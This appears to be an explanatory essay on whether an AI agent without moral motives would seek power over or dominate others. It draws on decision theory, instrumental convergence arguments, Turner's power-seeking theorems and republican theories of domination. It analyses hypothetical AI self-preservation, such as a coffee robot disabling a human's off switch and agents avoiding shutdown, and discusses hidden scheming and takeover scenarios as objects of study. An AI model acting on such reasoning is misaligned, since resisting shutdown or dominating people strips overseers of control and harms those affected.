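# Would an AI agent without moral motives have reason to dominate others?

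## What an AI agent without moral motives is

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing its own steps. It may write and run code, negotiate a purchase or steer a robot, and it adjusts when something gets in the way. People who study the risks of AI have long asked what a very capable agent would do to the humans and other machines around it. An agent that pursues its goals competently and cares about nobody is a harder worry to dismiss than the cruel or power-hungry machine of popular accounts. Whether its goals alone would give it reasons to control others depends partly on what goals and moral motives are, and on whether a very capable machine is likely to have goals without moral motives.

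### Goals, means and choice

A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about outcomes it ranks highly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for AI assistants, requiring that they have preferences about future states, reason about the consequences of actions, and behave in ways that bring the preferred states about. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives a rougher test based on outward behavior. If a system ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, ice cream is one of its goals. Neither the definitions nor the test mention feelings or consciousness.

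A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only because it helps with something else it wants. The stock example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might mine ore, but Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that it would care about mining only as a way to get raw material. If it found a better source of metal, it would have no reason to keep mining.

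The textbook model of choice for such an agent is *expected utility*. The agent gives every outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$, its utility, which says how highly the outcome ranks. For each action $a$ it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

Armstrong notes that humans and neural networks contain no such tidy table of numbers. The formula is still a good way to keep track of what an agent's choices depend on.

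Suppose a robot's only final goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, so a delivered cup is worth 1 to it and everything else is worth 0. It can take a long corridor, which gets the coffee there 90 percent of the time, or a shortcut, which works 95 percent of the time. The shortcut runs past a painter on a ladder, whom the robot has a 10 percent chance of knocking off. The robot gives no weight to harming the painter, so the expected utility is 0.90 for the corridor and 0.95 for the shortcut, and it takes the shortcut.

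### What moral motives would change

A *moral motive* is empathy, conscience or an ethical commitment that leads an agent to act independently of its other goals. Each would change the robot's choice differently.

A robot with empathy considers the painter's welfare when it ranks outcomes. If it counts a fall as a loss of $w$, the shortcut is worth 0.95 − 0.1$w$, so the robot goes the long way when $w$ is more than 0.5 and still takes the shortcut when $w$ is less. A robot without empathy counts the fall as a loss only if it spills the coffee.

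An agent with a conscience counts its own wrongdoing against an option, whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose the robot has promised to keep away from the ladder, and its conscience subtracts 0.1 from the value of breaking a promise. The value of the shortcut falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and the robot no longer chooses it. An agent without a conscience can still fear punishment, but that fear shrinks with the chance of getting caught. If the penalty is 0.1 and the chance of discovery is one in five, the robot subtracts only 0.02, which leaves the shortcut at 0.93, and the robot chooses it again.

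An ethical commitment rules out the shortcut before the robot weighs its options, so a robot committed to never endangering bystanders takes the corridor even when the shortcut is certain to succeed. Without commitments, the robot weighs every option and rejects one only if another scores higher.

An *amoral agent* is a goal-directed agent with none of these motives. It may still behave very well, for example by keeping its promises for years if that serves its goals. It is also not malicious. A malicious agent would assign a positive value to the painter's fall, and an agent that wanted status would assign a positive value to outranking the painter. The coffee robot does neither. If the two success rates were swapped, the painter would stay on the ladder because the robot would take the corridor as the route more likely to succeed, not out of kindness.

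Writers often compare an amoral AI agent to a human psychopath. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the phrase "ruthless sociopath" in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Byrnes means an AI that will lie, cheat and steal whenever that is to its advantage, and that is indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. The label fits those traits but is misleading in other ways. A human psychopath lacks empathy and remorse but keeps other human motives, such as the desire for status, excitement and revenge. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, likewise treats despots and psychopathic killers as products of natural selection in one species of primate. A psychopath also pursues his own interests, whereas an amoral agent's final goal may have nothing to do with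 the agent itself. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would melt itself down for wire if that led to more paperclips. Two copies of it could work together without conflict, since both would be working to increase the same total. Byrnes makes this point about any ruthless AI whose goals do not refer to itself.

### Can high intelligence come without ethics?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals in many kinds of situation. If the thesis is right, a machine could be highly intelligent and have no moral motives.

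Armstrong defends a weaker version of the thesis, because it is false if taken literally. A machine whose final goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. Leaving such cases aside, Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal. For an agent built on expected utility this is close to obvious, since one can replace the utility function $u$ and leave the planning machinery unchanged. For other designs, Armstrong places the burden of proof on those who deny the thesis. Someone who denies it for a particular goal, such as making paperclips, has to make the strong claim that neither evolution nor any course of training could ever produce a capable agent with that goal, and that a whole society trying for a million years would also fail.

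The argument is convincing about which agents can exist, but it provides little evidence about which ones companies will build. Armstrong accepts this, and offers the thesis to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not supply good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the similarly modest lesson that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it cares about human welfare or has any built-in aversion to power.

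Petersen argues that a very intelligent machine would also be ethical. Programmers cannot spell out a complex goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. To learn this, it needs a standard of correctness, but if that standard were a further goal, the further goal would be its real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard instead, so the machine would adjust its candidate goals, plans and beliefs until they fit together. Coherence over time already makes it cooperate with its future selves. Petersen argues that when software can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a successor, or between a past self and the human designers. The machine would therefore consult its designers' goals, and then everyone else's, in settling its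 own. Reconciling everyone's goals is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. The estimate allows for machines with goals simple enough to specify exactly, though Petersen suspects that even a simple goal might become complicated once the machine's basic picture of the world changed. The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from the machine to its designers, because a machine can learn exactly what its designers wanted without adopting it as a goal, and use that knowledge for its own purposes.

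Critics of orthogonality have drawn a different argument from experience with language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn by predicting text that humans wrote. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws its test cases from science fiction, presents its results as evidence against the thesis, arguing that general intelligence seems to come with common sense. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the thesis does not apply to language models because they absorb human values and human knowledge from the same text. Both arguments concern how likely a language model is to be amoral, so they do not affect Armstrong's claim about what can exist.

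Knowing what is moral is also different from caring about it. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), language models show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. That understanding protects against misunderstandings, but an amoral agent can understand that the painter would mind falling and still not care.

Heylighen objects more generally that intelligence cut off from values would be overwhelmed by possibilities, because no physical computer can calculate a realistic utility function over everything that might happen. This rules out exact calculation but not approximation, which chess programs use to win without calculating every possible game.

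### The urge to dominate

Even if a capable agent could lack moral motives, it wouldn't want control over anyone, according to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, who used intelligence to gain rank and rank to reproduce. On their view, intelligence no more produces a wish to rule others than horns do. Evidence from other intelligent animals supports this. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

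Pinker similarly argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. In humans, evolution happened to bundle reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. This is the orthogonality thesis again, though Pinker uses it to reassure. If intelligence implies no particular goals, it doesn't imply kindness any more than it implies megalomania.

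Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI does face a kind of natural selection, in which competition among companies and militaries will favor selfish systems. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports this argument and replies that domestication is a better comparison. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and customers want friendly systems. That seems right as long as people keep making those decisions.

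A more damaging reply accepts the claims about evolution but denies that they matter. In an online exchange about the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy decision problem. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, with probability $p$, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − $p$ if it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 if it presses it, so pressing is the best plan for any $p$ above zero. This holds even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Elliot Olds, another participant, made the general point that power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal.

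Zador replied that attacking humans is risky in a realistic world, because they might retaliate or build robots whose only job is to stop other robots from killing people. Russell's calculation can include this risk. If pressing the button lowers the robot's chance of success by $c$, the robot has reason to press it only when $p$ is greater than $c$. Russell and Zador disagree about the size of $c$, but the calculation is consistent with both Russell's point that the robot needs no urge to dominate and Zador's point that it may have no reason to press the button.

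LeCun also answered that the robot's reason for protecting itself disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only a fool would build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, just as only a fool would build a car without brakes. Pinker, too, finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it. Russell responded that companies give machines the wrong objective all the time, and that Facebook itself had done so when it maximized clicks. Whoever is right about designers, a safeguard term that makes a robot count harm to people against an action plays the role of a moral motive. By insisting on such terms, LeCun concedes that a robot without them would be a problem.

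### Byrnes's argument that capable AI will be ruthless

Are developers likely to end up with an amoral agent, then? Byrnes thinks that with present methods they almost certainly will, once AI is capable enough. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that could build up companies or invent new sciences for years on its own would be doing things that random action would essentially never achieve. Something has to explain how it finds the right actions.
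2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that will bring about the futures it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or it copies what skilled humans do.
3. Search is ruthless by default.
4. Copying humans is not, because the humans it copies are not ruthless.
5. Copying cannot take a machine far beyond what humans already know, and a superintelligence would have to go far beyond it.

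So a superintelligence will rely on search and will be ruthless, unless someone invents a technique that prevents it. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, built around reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever actions led to reward) and explicit planning. But the conclusion would be the same if someone rebuilt language models to reach superintelligence.

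Search algorithms are said to be ruthless because they find whatever maximizes an objective, by any means available. If the objective is for a human to be happy, drugging the human becomes a candidate plan. A system penalized for lying learns to avoid getting caught lying, which is the difference between conscience and fear of punishment in the coffee example. Byrnes adds that researchers who worked with such algorithms before language models became dominant saw this ruthlessness constantly.

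Byrnes argues that most humans are not sociopaths, even though they search for means to their ends, because evolution gave them social instincts. He thinks there is probably a way to build similar instincts into machines, but nobody has found it.

Byrnes supports the claim about copying with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a box with a virtual world. Humans in that position invented language, science and industry from nothing. The models would have to keep learning from their own new ideas, and errors would pile up unless something sorted the good ideas from the bad. Byrnes argues that this sorting has to rest on some objective and would, over centuries, dilute whatever decency the models had picked up from human text.

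### The case for human-like motives

Commenters on Byrnes's essay questioned the choice between search and copying. One asked why a language model could not learn to search as humans do, social instincts included. Another thought it more likely than not that developers could train a good character into a model and preserve it by continuing the character training while the model learns. People interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values, and perhaps the same would happen with a model. Byrnes replied that people who expect this tend not to say where the new training data would come from.

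Another objection is that pretending to be a good ally is hard. Humans evolved under pressure to *seem* like good allies, and most became good allies in fact, because a false front is hard to keep up when others are watching closely. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than people watch each other. Byrnes doubts that the front is hard to keep up. He argues that lying wears most people out emotionally because they are not sociopaths, and that training against signs of scheming would teach a model to hide them.

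Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, provide the best evidence that today's models have something like human motives. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters from its training text, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Researchers who trained a model to slip security holes into code found that it also began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. Learning to write insecure code would not by itself explain those desires, but a shift toward the kind of character who would sabotage code would. When the instructions explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this effect.

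A human-like agent may still be unkind. Marks and colleagues expect any dangerous behavior to arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An agent with those traits may want to hurt someone, so it is not amoral in the sense defined here. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals, or whether the underlying model might be playing the Assistant to pursue goals of its own.

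Much of Byrnes's case depends on the claim that long stretches of independent learning dilute human values, which Byrnes supports with a thought experiment. Byrnes does say what would count against the case. Byrnes would be "DEFINITELY" confused if a model trained by reinforcement alone, with no human text to start from, turned out non-psychopathic, and "PROBABLY" confused if a model still behaved decently after reinforcement training had turned its written reasoning into gibberish. Until someone runs such tests, the amoral agent is a serious possibility for future systems, though it is doubtful that current systems fit the description.

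### The question in exact form

An amoral agent has no urge to dominate and no scruple against it. Faced with another agent, human or artificial, that could help it or get in its way, it can leave the other alone, trade with it, control it or remove it. Russell's robot removes someone, which is a different thing from making that person work. Control is the choice only if

$$EU(\text{control}) > \max\{EU(\text{leave alone}),\ EU(\text{trade}),\ EU(\text{remove})\}$$

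where each term includes what the action costs and how others may respond. That control would be useful is therefore not enough. It has to beat the alternatives, and whether it does depends on what the agent wants, what it can do, and what the others can do back. Which actions towards others would such an agent's goals recommend, and under what conditions?

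## What counts as dominating another agent

Slave owners, employers and customers have some control over what other people do. An amoral agent might have good reason to want one of these kinds of control but not the others, so it matters which kind we mean by "control". Political theorists have argued about this for decades with human masters in mind, and much of their work also applies to machines.

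### Power to do things and power over others

*Power* in the broad sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money gives people this kind of power, and so does knowing how to build a bridge. Power over somebody is different, and its best-known definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he wrote that A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do something that B would not have done anyway. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they were going to do that anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they meant to follow does have power over them.

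Dahl also proposed a measure. Suppose a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and the chance rises to 99 in 100 if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$M = P(\text{reads} \mid \text{threat}) - P(\text{reads} \mid \text{no threat}) = 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$$

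If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, the professor has no power over Jones by that means.

Dahl's measure depends only on how much Jones's behavior changes. A $500 prize that worked equally well would also score 0.98, and the score would be the same whether or not Jones could appeal to a dean. Power over someone can also be harmless. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their good. We need a narrower definition than Dahl's to pick out what people fear from a master or a machine.

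### Domination without interference

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) holds that one agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will, with no effective check, even if it never does. Pettit imagines someone facing a row of open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. She walks through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her.

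The classic case is a slave with a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that the slave gradually learns to read his master's moods and so gets into trouble less often. If freedom were just the absence of interference, flattering his master would make the slave freer. Most people would say that he has made his life better but is no freer than before.

Interference can also occur without domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the trivial case of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favorite seat and upsets her plans. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for them that night and Bob refuses, he interferes with her, but he is acting on her instructions and answers to her for it, so he doesn't dominate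 her.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a check on power effective. Some look for reliable rules that everyone knows, while others think the people affected must themselves have control. On both views, a master's good mood doesn't count, because a check must still stand in the way if the powerful party comes to want to interfere. Locks, courts and allies who would retaliate all do this. Pettit speaks of being able to interfere with little difficulty or danger, which makes domination a matter of degree. Checks therefore matter even to an amoral agent, because difficulty and danger lower the expected utility of interfering.

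Pettit thinks a mugger dominates his victim. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that this view faces a dilemma. If the capacity to interfere is enough, the mugger dominates everyone in the park whom he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he has to point the gun at someone, domination is just interference. Pettit answers that the capacity must be ready for use and that the mugger must be aware of it, so a man who left his gun at home dominates nobody. Gädeke finds this insufficient and reserves the word "domination" for power that laws or social norms sustain, such as a slave owner's.

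That restriction suits social criticism better than it suits predictions about AI. A machine might gain power over people through a security flaw, with no law or custom behind it, and Pettit's broader definition covers that case. Other writers define domination as the use of power rather than the capacity to use it. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), one party dominates another by shaping the other's conduct to serve its own goals, without regard for what the other wants from life. Both ideas are useful, so *domination* here means the unchecked capacity, and *subordination* means using that capacity to make another agent work for one's own ends.

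### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

The AI researcher John Wentworth divides power differently, into dominance, bargaining power and getting what you want. He uses "dominance" to mean a place in a ranking where those below back down, which is close to domination but not the same.

His example of dominance is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more. He was at the top of an enormous hierarchy but apparently got poor terms of trade. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, was in the opposite position in 2012, when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion. He presumably had a great deal of money but only 13 employees to command.

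During the smallpox wave of 1774, Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer without rank or riches, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease that protects against smallpox. Edward Jenner popularized the method 20 years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox, also in 1774. Money and authority were little help when hardly anyone could tell real protection from the many fakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related suggestion that humans may be less afraid of losing their influence over other things to AI than of losing their ability to set and reach goals.

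Wentworth thinks very capable agents would rely little on dominance. He regards it as a simple trick that evolved because it helped animals that aren't very clever avoid fighting. He expects an AI taking over the world to care more about bargaining and getting things done than about displaying rank, which is what people tend to picture when they imagine such a takeover.

One critic replied that this is backwards. In the critic's view, dominance will stay crucial however clever the agents are, because defense, law, taxes and public spending depend on it, while insights like Jesty's will become plentiful as intelligence becomes abundant. I think the two views are right about different things.

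Agents may well not need an instinct for backing down, but credible threats don't depend on instinct. Systrom's money was worth having because courts and police would act against anyone who stole it. A police force that answers to courts is checked by them, so it doesn't dominate in Pettit's sense. Capable agents will probably still want some force behind their bargains, but it's unclear whether any of them needs unchecked force of its own.

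### A benevolent master

Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, meaning that it would care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us anyway. By assumption, it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so we would be safe from its interference only as long as it didn't want to interfere. Depending on someone else's will in this way is what Pettit means by being dominated.

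Sparrow argues that a machine that asks people what they want and then does it protects their freedom only if they can enforce their answer, as citizens can in the last resort by overthrowing a government. Even a guarantee that the machine will never want to harm anyone is not enough for Sparrow, because it still could if it wanted to. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the machine were unable to act against them, and doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence like that.

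Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, comes to a similar view by looking at institutions. Legislatures hand power to central banks whose staff know more than legislators do, but legislatures can still monitor the banks and take the power back. To contest an interference, people have to be able to tell that it is arbitrary, and they can't if whoever interferes is far enough above them in ability. Rost thinks better institutions can't solve this problem and that it calls for new political theory.

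Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers Sparrow that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Whether people should mind is a separate question from what the machine has reason to do. If Sparrow is right, a capable enough machine dominates everyone within its reach just by existing, whatever its goals. Its goals matter when it could acquire that capacity, when others try to check it, or when it could use the capacity. Bales concentrates on use for much the same reason. Once AI systems run armies and economies and successfully pursue power, they fairly clearly dominate in the sense of having the capacity, and the harder question is whether they would exercise it.

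### Subordinate, trade, remove or leave alone

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and relies on a technician, Rosa, to repair the pumps. It wants her to work nights. It can *trade*, by offering double pay. It can *subordinate* her, by threatening to publish her medical records when nobody can stop it. It can *remove* her, by buying a repair robot and canceling her badge, or by worse means. If the pumps run well without her, it can *leave her alone*.

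Pettit's treatment of offers helps separate trade from subordination. An offer that Rosa can refuse adds an option and leaves the old ones unchanged, so she can still go home at five. A threat replaces an old option with a worse one, because going home at five now means her records become public. An offer she can't refuse reduces her freedom just as a threat does, even if she welcomes it. The same test distinguishes the $500 prize from the failing grade, which Dahl's measure could not do.

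*Manipulation* works by misrepresenting the choices someone faces. If the agent forges a message from Rosa's boss telling her to work nights, she does so because she believes she is following orders, though the agent has neither threatened nor paid her. This is subordination if the agent can do it whenever it likes and she has no way of finding out. If she can easily phone her boss, she has a check on the agent. The agent could instead remove her with a forged dismissal letter, or defraud her in a trade by lying about the pay. Manipulation is therefore a means to several of the four options rather than a separate one.

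*Economic dependence* is harder to classify. Pettit argues that poverty, or an employer's bargaining advantage, makes it easier for particular agents to dominate particular people. Suppose Rosa can find no other job and has a sick child to support. The agent employing her can then get her to work night shifts by hinting that it may fire her. The arrangement still looks like trade, but she can no longer refuse the shifts.

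Bales considers whether an AI that pays people for their labor dominates them. On one view, it does unless it uses its power in order to benefit them. On another, it doesn't as long as they actually benefit. Bales leans toward the first, stricter view. But an amoral agent never acts for anyone else's sake, so on that view it would seem to dominate even a well-paid worker who could leave tomorrow for an equally good job. Whether the worker can refuse seems a better test of domination.

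An agent can harm people without trying to control them. The plant might poison Rosa's well without the agent ever considering her. Bales points out that an AI with very large ambitions could take the resources people live on even if the people were of no use to it and posed no threat. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, compare this to the way people kill animals as a side effect of developing land. Taking those resources could be as deadly as any tyranny, even though the AI wouldn't be giving anyone orders.

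### Hard cases

A kind owner who lets a dog roam the house freely still dominates it, even if the owner never makes it do anything. Sparrow observes that pets work to please the people who feed them, and expects that humans would pander to a superintelligence in the same way. A dominant party can therefore get service without threatening anyone. The relationship becomes subordination when the owner starts to rely on such service, for instance by withholding dinner until the dog does its tricks.

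A sole supplier's power over a buyer depends on what it sells. The only shop in town that stocks a certain brand of tea can annoy its customers by dropping it, but it can't control their lives. If the only company that can supply a hospital with electricity may cut the hospital off whenever it pleases, it can demand things that have nothing to do with electricity, such as the dismissal of a doctor who criticized the company. A second supplier, a backup generator or an enforceable contract would each reduce the company's power. The same goes for an AI agent that rents out the computers on which another AI agent runs.

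Pettit counts an employer who can fire workers at will as dominating them, however indulgent the employer is. How far a particular manager dominates a worker depends on the worker's protections. A worker with savings and another job offer has little to fear from dismissal, and a manager who must justify a dismissal to a tribunal can't threaten it for any purpose he likes. Without such protections, a manager can pay a worker for the agreed work and still subordinate her by using the threat of dismissal to make her do other things.

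The remaining case is an AI that could seize control but never does. It has not subordinated anyone, but it already dominates people if it knows it could seize control immediately. If it would first need months of preparation, during which people could notice and stop it, its domination is only potential. Levinstein and Rushing make a similar point about someone who could become king of the world but declines. That person is powerful, but less so than an actual king, who can direct resources more easily.

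### Why gaining power is not yet subordinating anyone

Power can mean domination over others or the ability to do things. Domination always has a loser, because whoever dominates must dominate somebody, but one party can become able to do more without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients can do more as well. The usual claim about AI, that power is useful for almost any goal, concerns the ability to do things. Bales shows that some people switch between the two meanings when they argue that AI systems will gain power and that humans will therefore lose it, since one party's gain is another's loss.

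Bales gives two reasons why an agent that wants this power might also want power over humans: to use their labor, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons depend on how capable the agent is. A weak agent couldn't control people, and a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from their anger. The incentive is therefore greatest in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, though Bales accepts that this zone may not exist, since any system able to control people might be too capable to need them. Even within the zone, trade could be a safer way to get labor than force, because people who are forced may fight back with any AI systems they still control.

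Human choices show the same difference between the two kinds of power. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that nearly everyone would accept an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president of the United States. The presidency brings far more control over other people, but it would get in the way of playing professional baseball, for someone who wanted to do that. Likewise, an amoral agent can't put the resources it uses to control others toward its final goal. A reason to gain power becomes a reason to subordinate others only if they have something to contribute and forcing them to provide it works better than paying for it or doing without.

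## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

A robot that fetches coffee and a machine that makes paperclips have different goals, but both would do better with more money, more electricity and a guarantee that nobody will switch them off. The usual argument that AI agents will seek power starts from this observation. If the argument works, people can predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its ultimate goal. That would be useful because nobody can yet be sure what goals a machine will have after training.

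### From Omohundro to Bostrom

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot that only plays chess. In a passage quoted in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), he says that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the danger to others. Omohundro called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody has to program them in, because the robot can't win games when it is off and wins more of them with more computing power.

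In 2012 Nick Bostrom put the idea in general form. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, as Christian Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Power covers most of Bostrom's list, since an agent can do nothing once it is destroyed and can do more with money than without it.

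The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A very capable agent could have more or less any final goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, power would nearly always help the agent reach it.
3. A capable agent does what helps it reach its goal.
4. So a very capable agent will probably seek power, at other people's expense if necessary.

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with humans for years, then destroy them as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits.

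David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this reasoning conflates three claims of very different strength. *Goal Realization* says that power would raise the chances of success for many goals. *Goal Pursuit* says that many intelligent agents would actually seek power. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* says that they would seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money illustrates the difference. Almost everyone could use more of it, and most people work for some, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Bostrom's premises support Goal Realization fairly directly, but the frightening conclusion depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

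### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent needs anything like a human instinct for power to seek it, and answered with a proof rather than examples. They model the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the moves available in each state, and a reward for being in each state. At every step the agent collects the reward for its current state and then makes a move. It values later rewards less, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing moves that maximizes the total discounted reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is that maximum when the agent starts in state $s$ and the rewards are $R$.

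On their definition, a state gives an agent a lot of power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. So they take the average of the optimal value over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ stands for the average. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into a per-step figure. Without the fraction, the result would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

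A robot in a lobby can switch itself off for good or walk into the office. Once there, it can stay or move permanently to the garden. We don't know the robot's goal, so we treat the rewards for being off, in the office and in the garden as three independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of being off is 1/2. A robot in the office can settle in whichever of the two places has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER of the office is 2/3. If the robot had nine such places to choose from, the POWER of the office would be 9/10.

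The robot does not value POWER for its own sake, but it tends to go where POWER is higher. Walking into the office is the better move with probability $1/2 + \gamma/6$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 65 percent. For an extremely patient robot it is nearly 67 percent, because switching off is then the best plan only if being off is better than both the office and the garden.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't assume rewards are uniform random numbers. They start with any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. If one move opens up a region containing a relabeled copy of everything that another move opens up, and the agent has no other way into either region, then at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favor the first move as favor the second.

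Suppose the robot is in the lobby, and one of the three states is worth 1 while the other two are worth nothing. The robot goes into the office in two of the three cases, when the valuable state is the office or the garden. Now suppose two states are worth 1 and one is worth nothing. If being off is worthless, the robot goes into the office. If the office is worthless, it switches itself off, because reaching the garden takes an extra step. If the garden is worthless, it is indifferent. The robot therefore prefers the office in one case, prefers switching off in another, and has no preference in the third. So "most reward functions" in the theorem means at least half, and sometimes exactly half.

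The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the current state, and an agent that always finds the best policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, defends optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents. The model leaves out training, so the theorem counts reward functions regardless of how likely a developer would be to produce them. The model also has only one agent, so it can't show how one agent's POWER affects another's.

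Other theorems change some of these assumptions. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Tarsney describes, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent decides how to divide its resources among them. What it spends at one step determines what it has at the next, so the model includes gathering resources directly instead of inferring it from a preference for open options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement of perfect choice and cover a broad class of decision-makers that can be given different goals by changing a parameter. They also show that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as the number of symmetries grows. In one toy environment, at least three-quarters of the swapped reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one in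 a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar also use mathematics, not experiments, to study goals that an agent has learned. As Clark summarizes their result, an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

### Does counting states prove anything?

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will gather resources to the detriment of everyone around them. Thorstad replies that they barely argue for this, and that it doesn't follow from their result that agents put themselves in a better position to reach their goals. That would be just as true of an agent whose goal is to save the whales.

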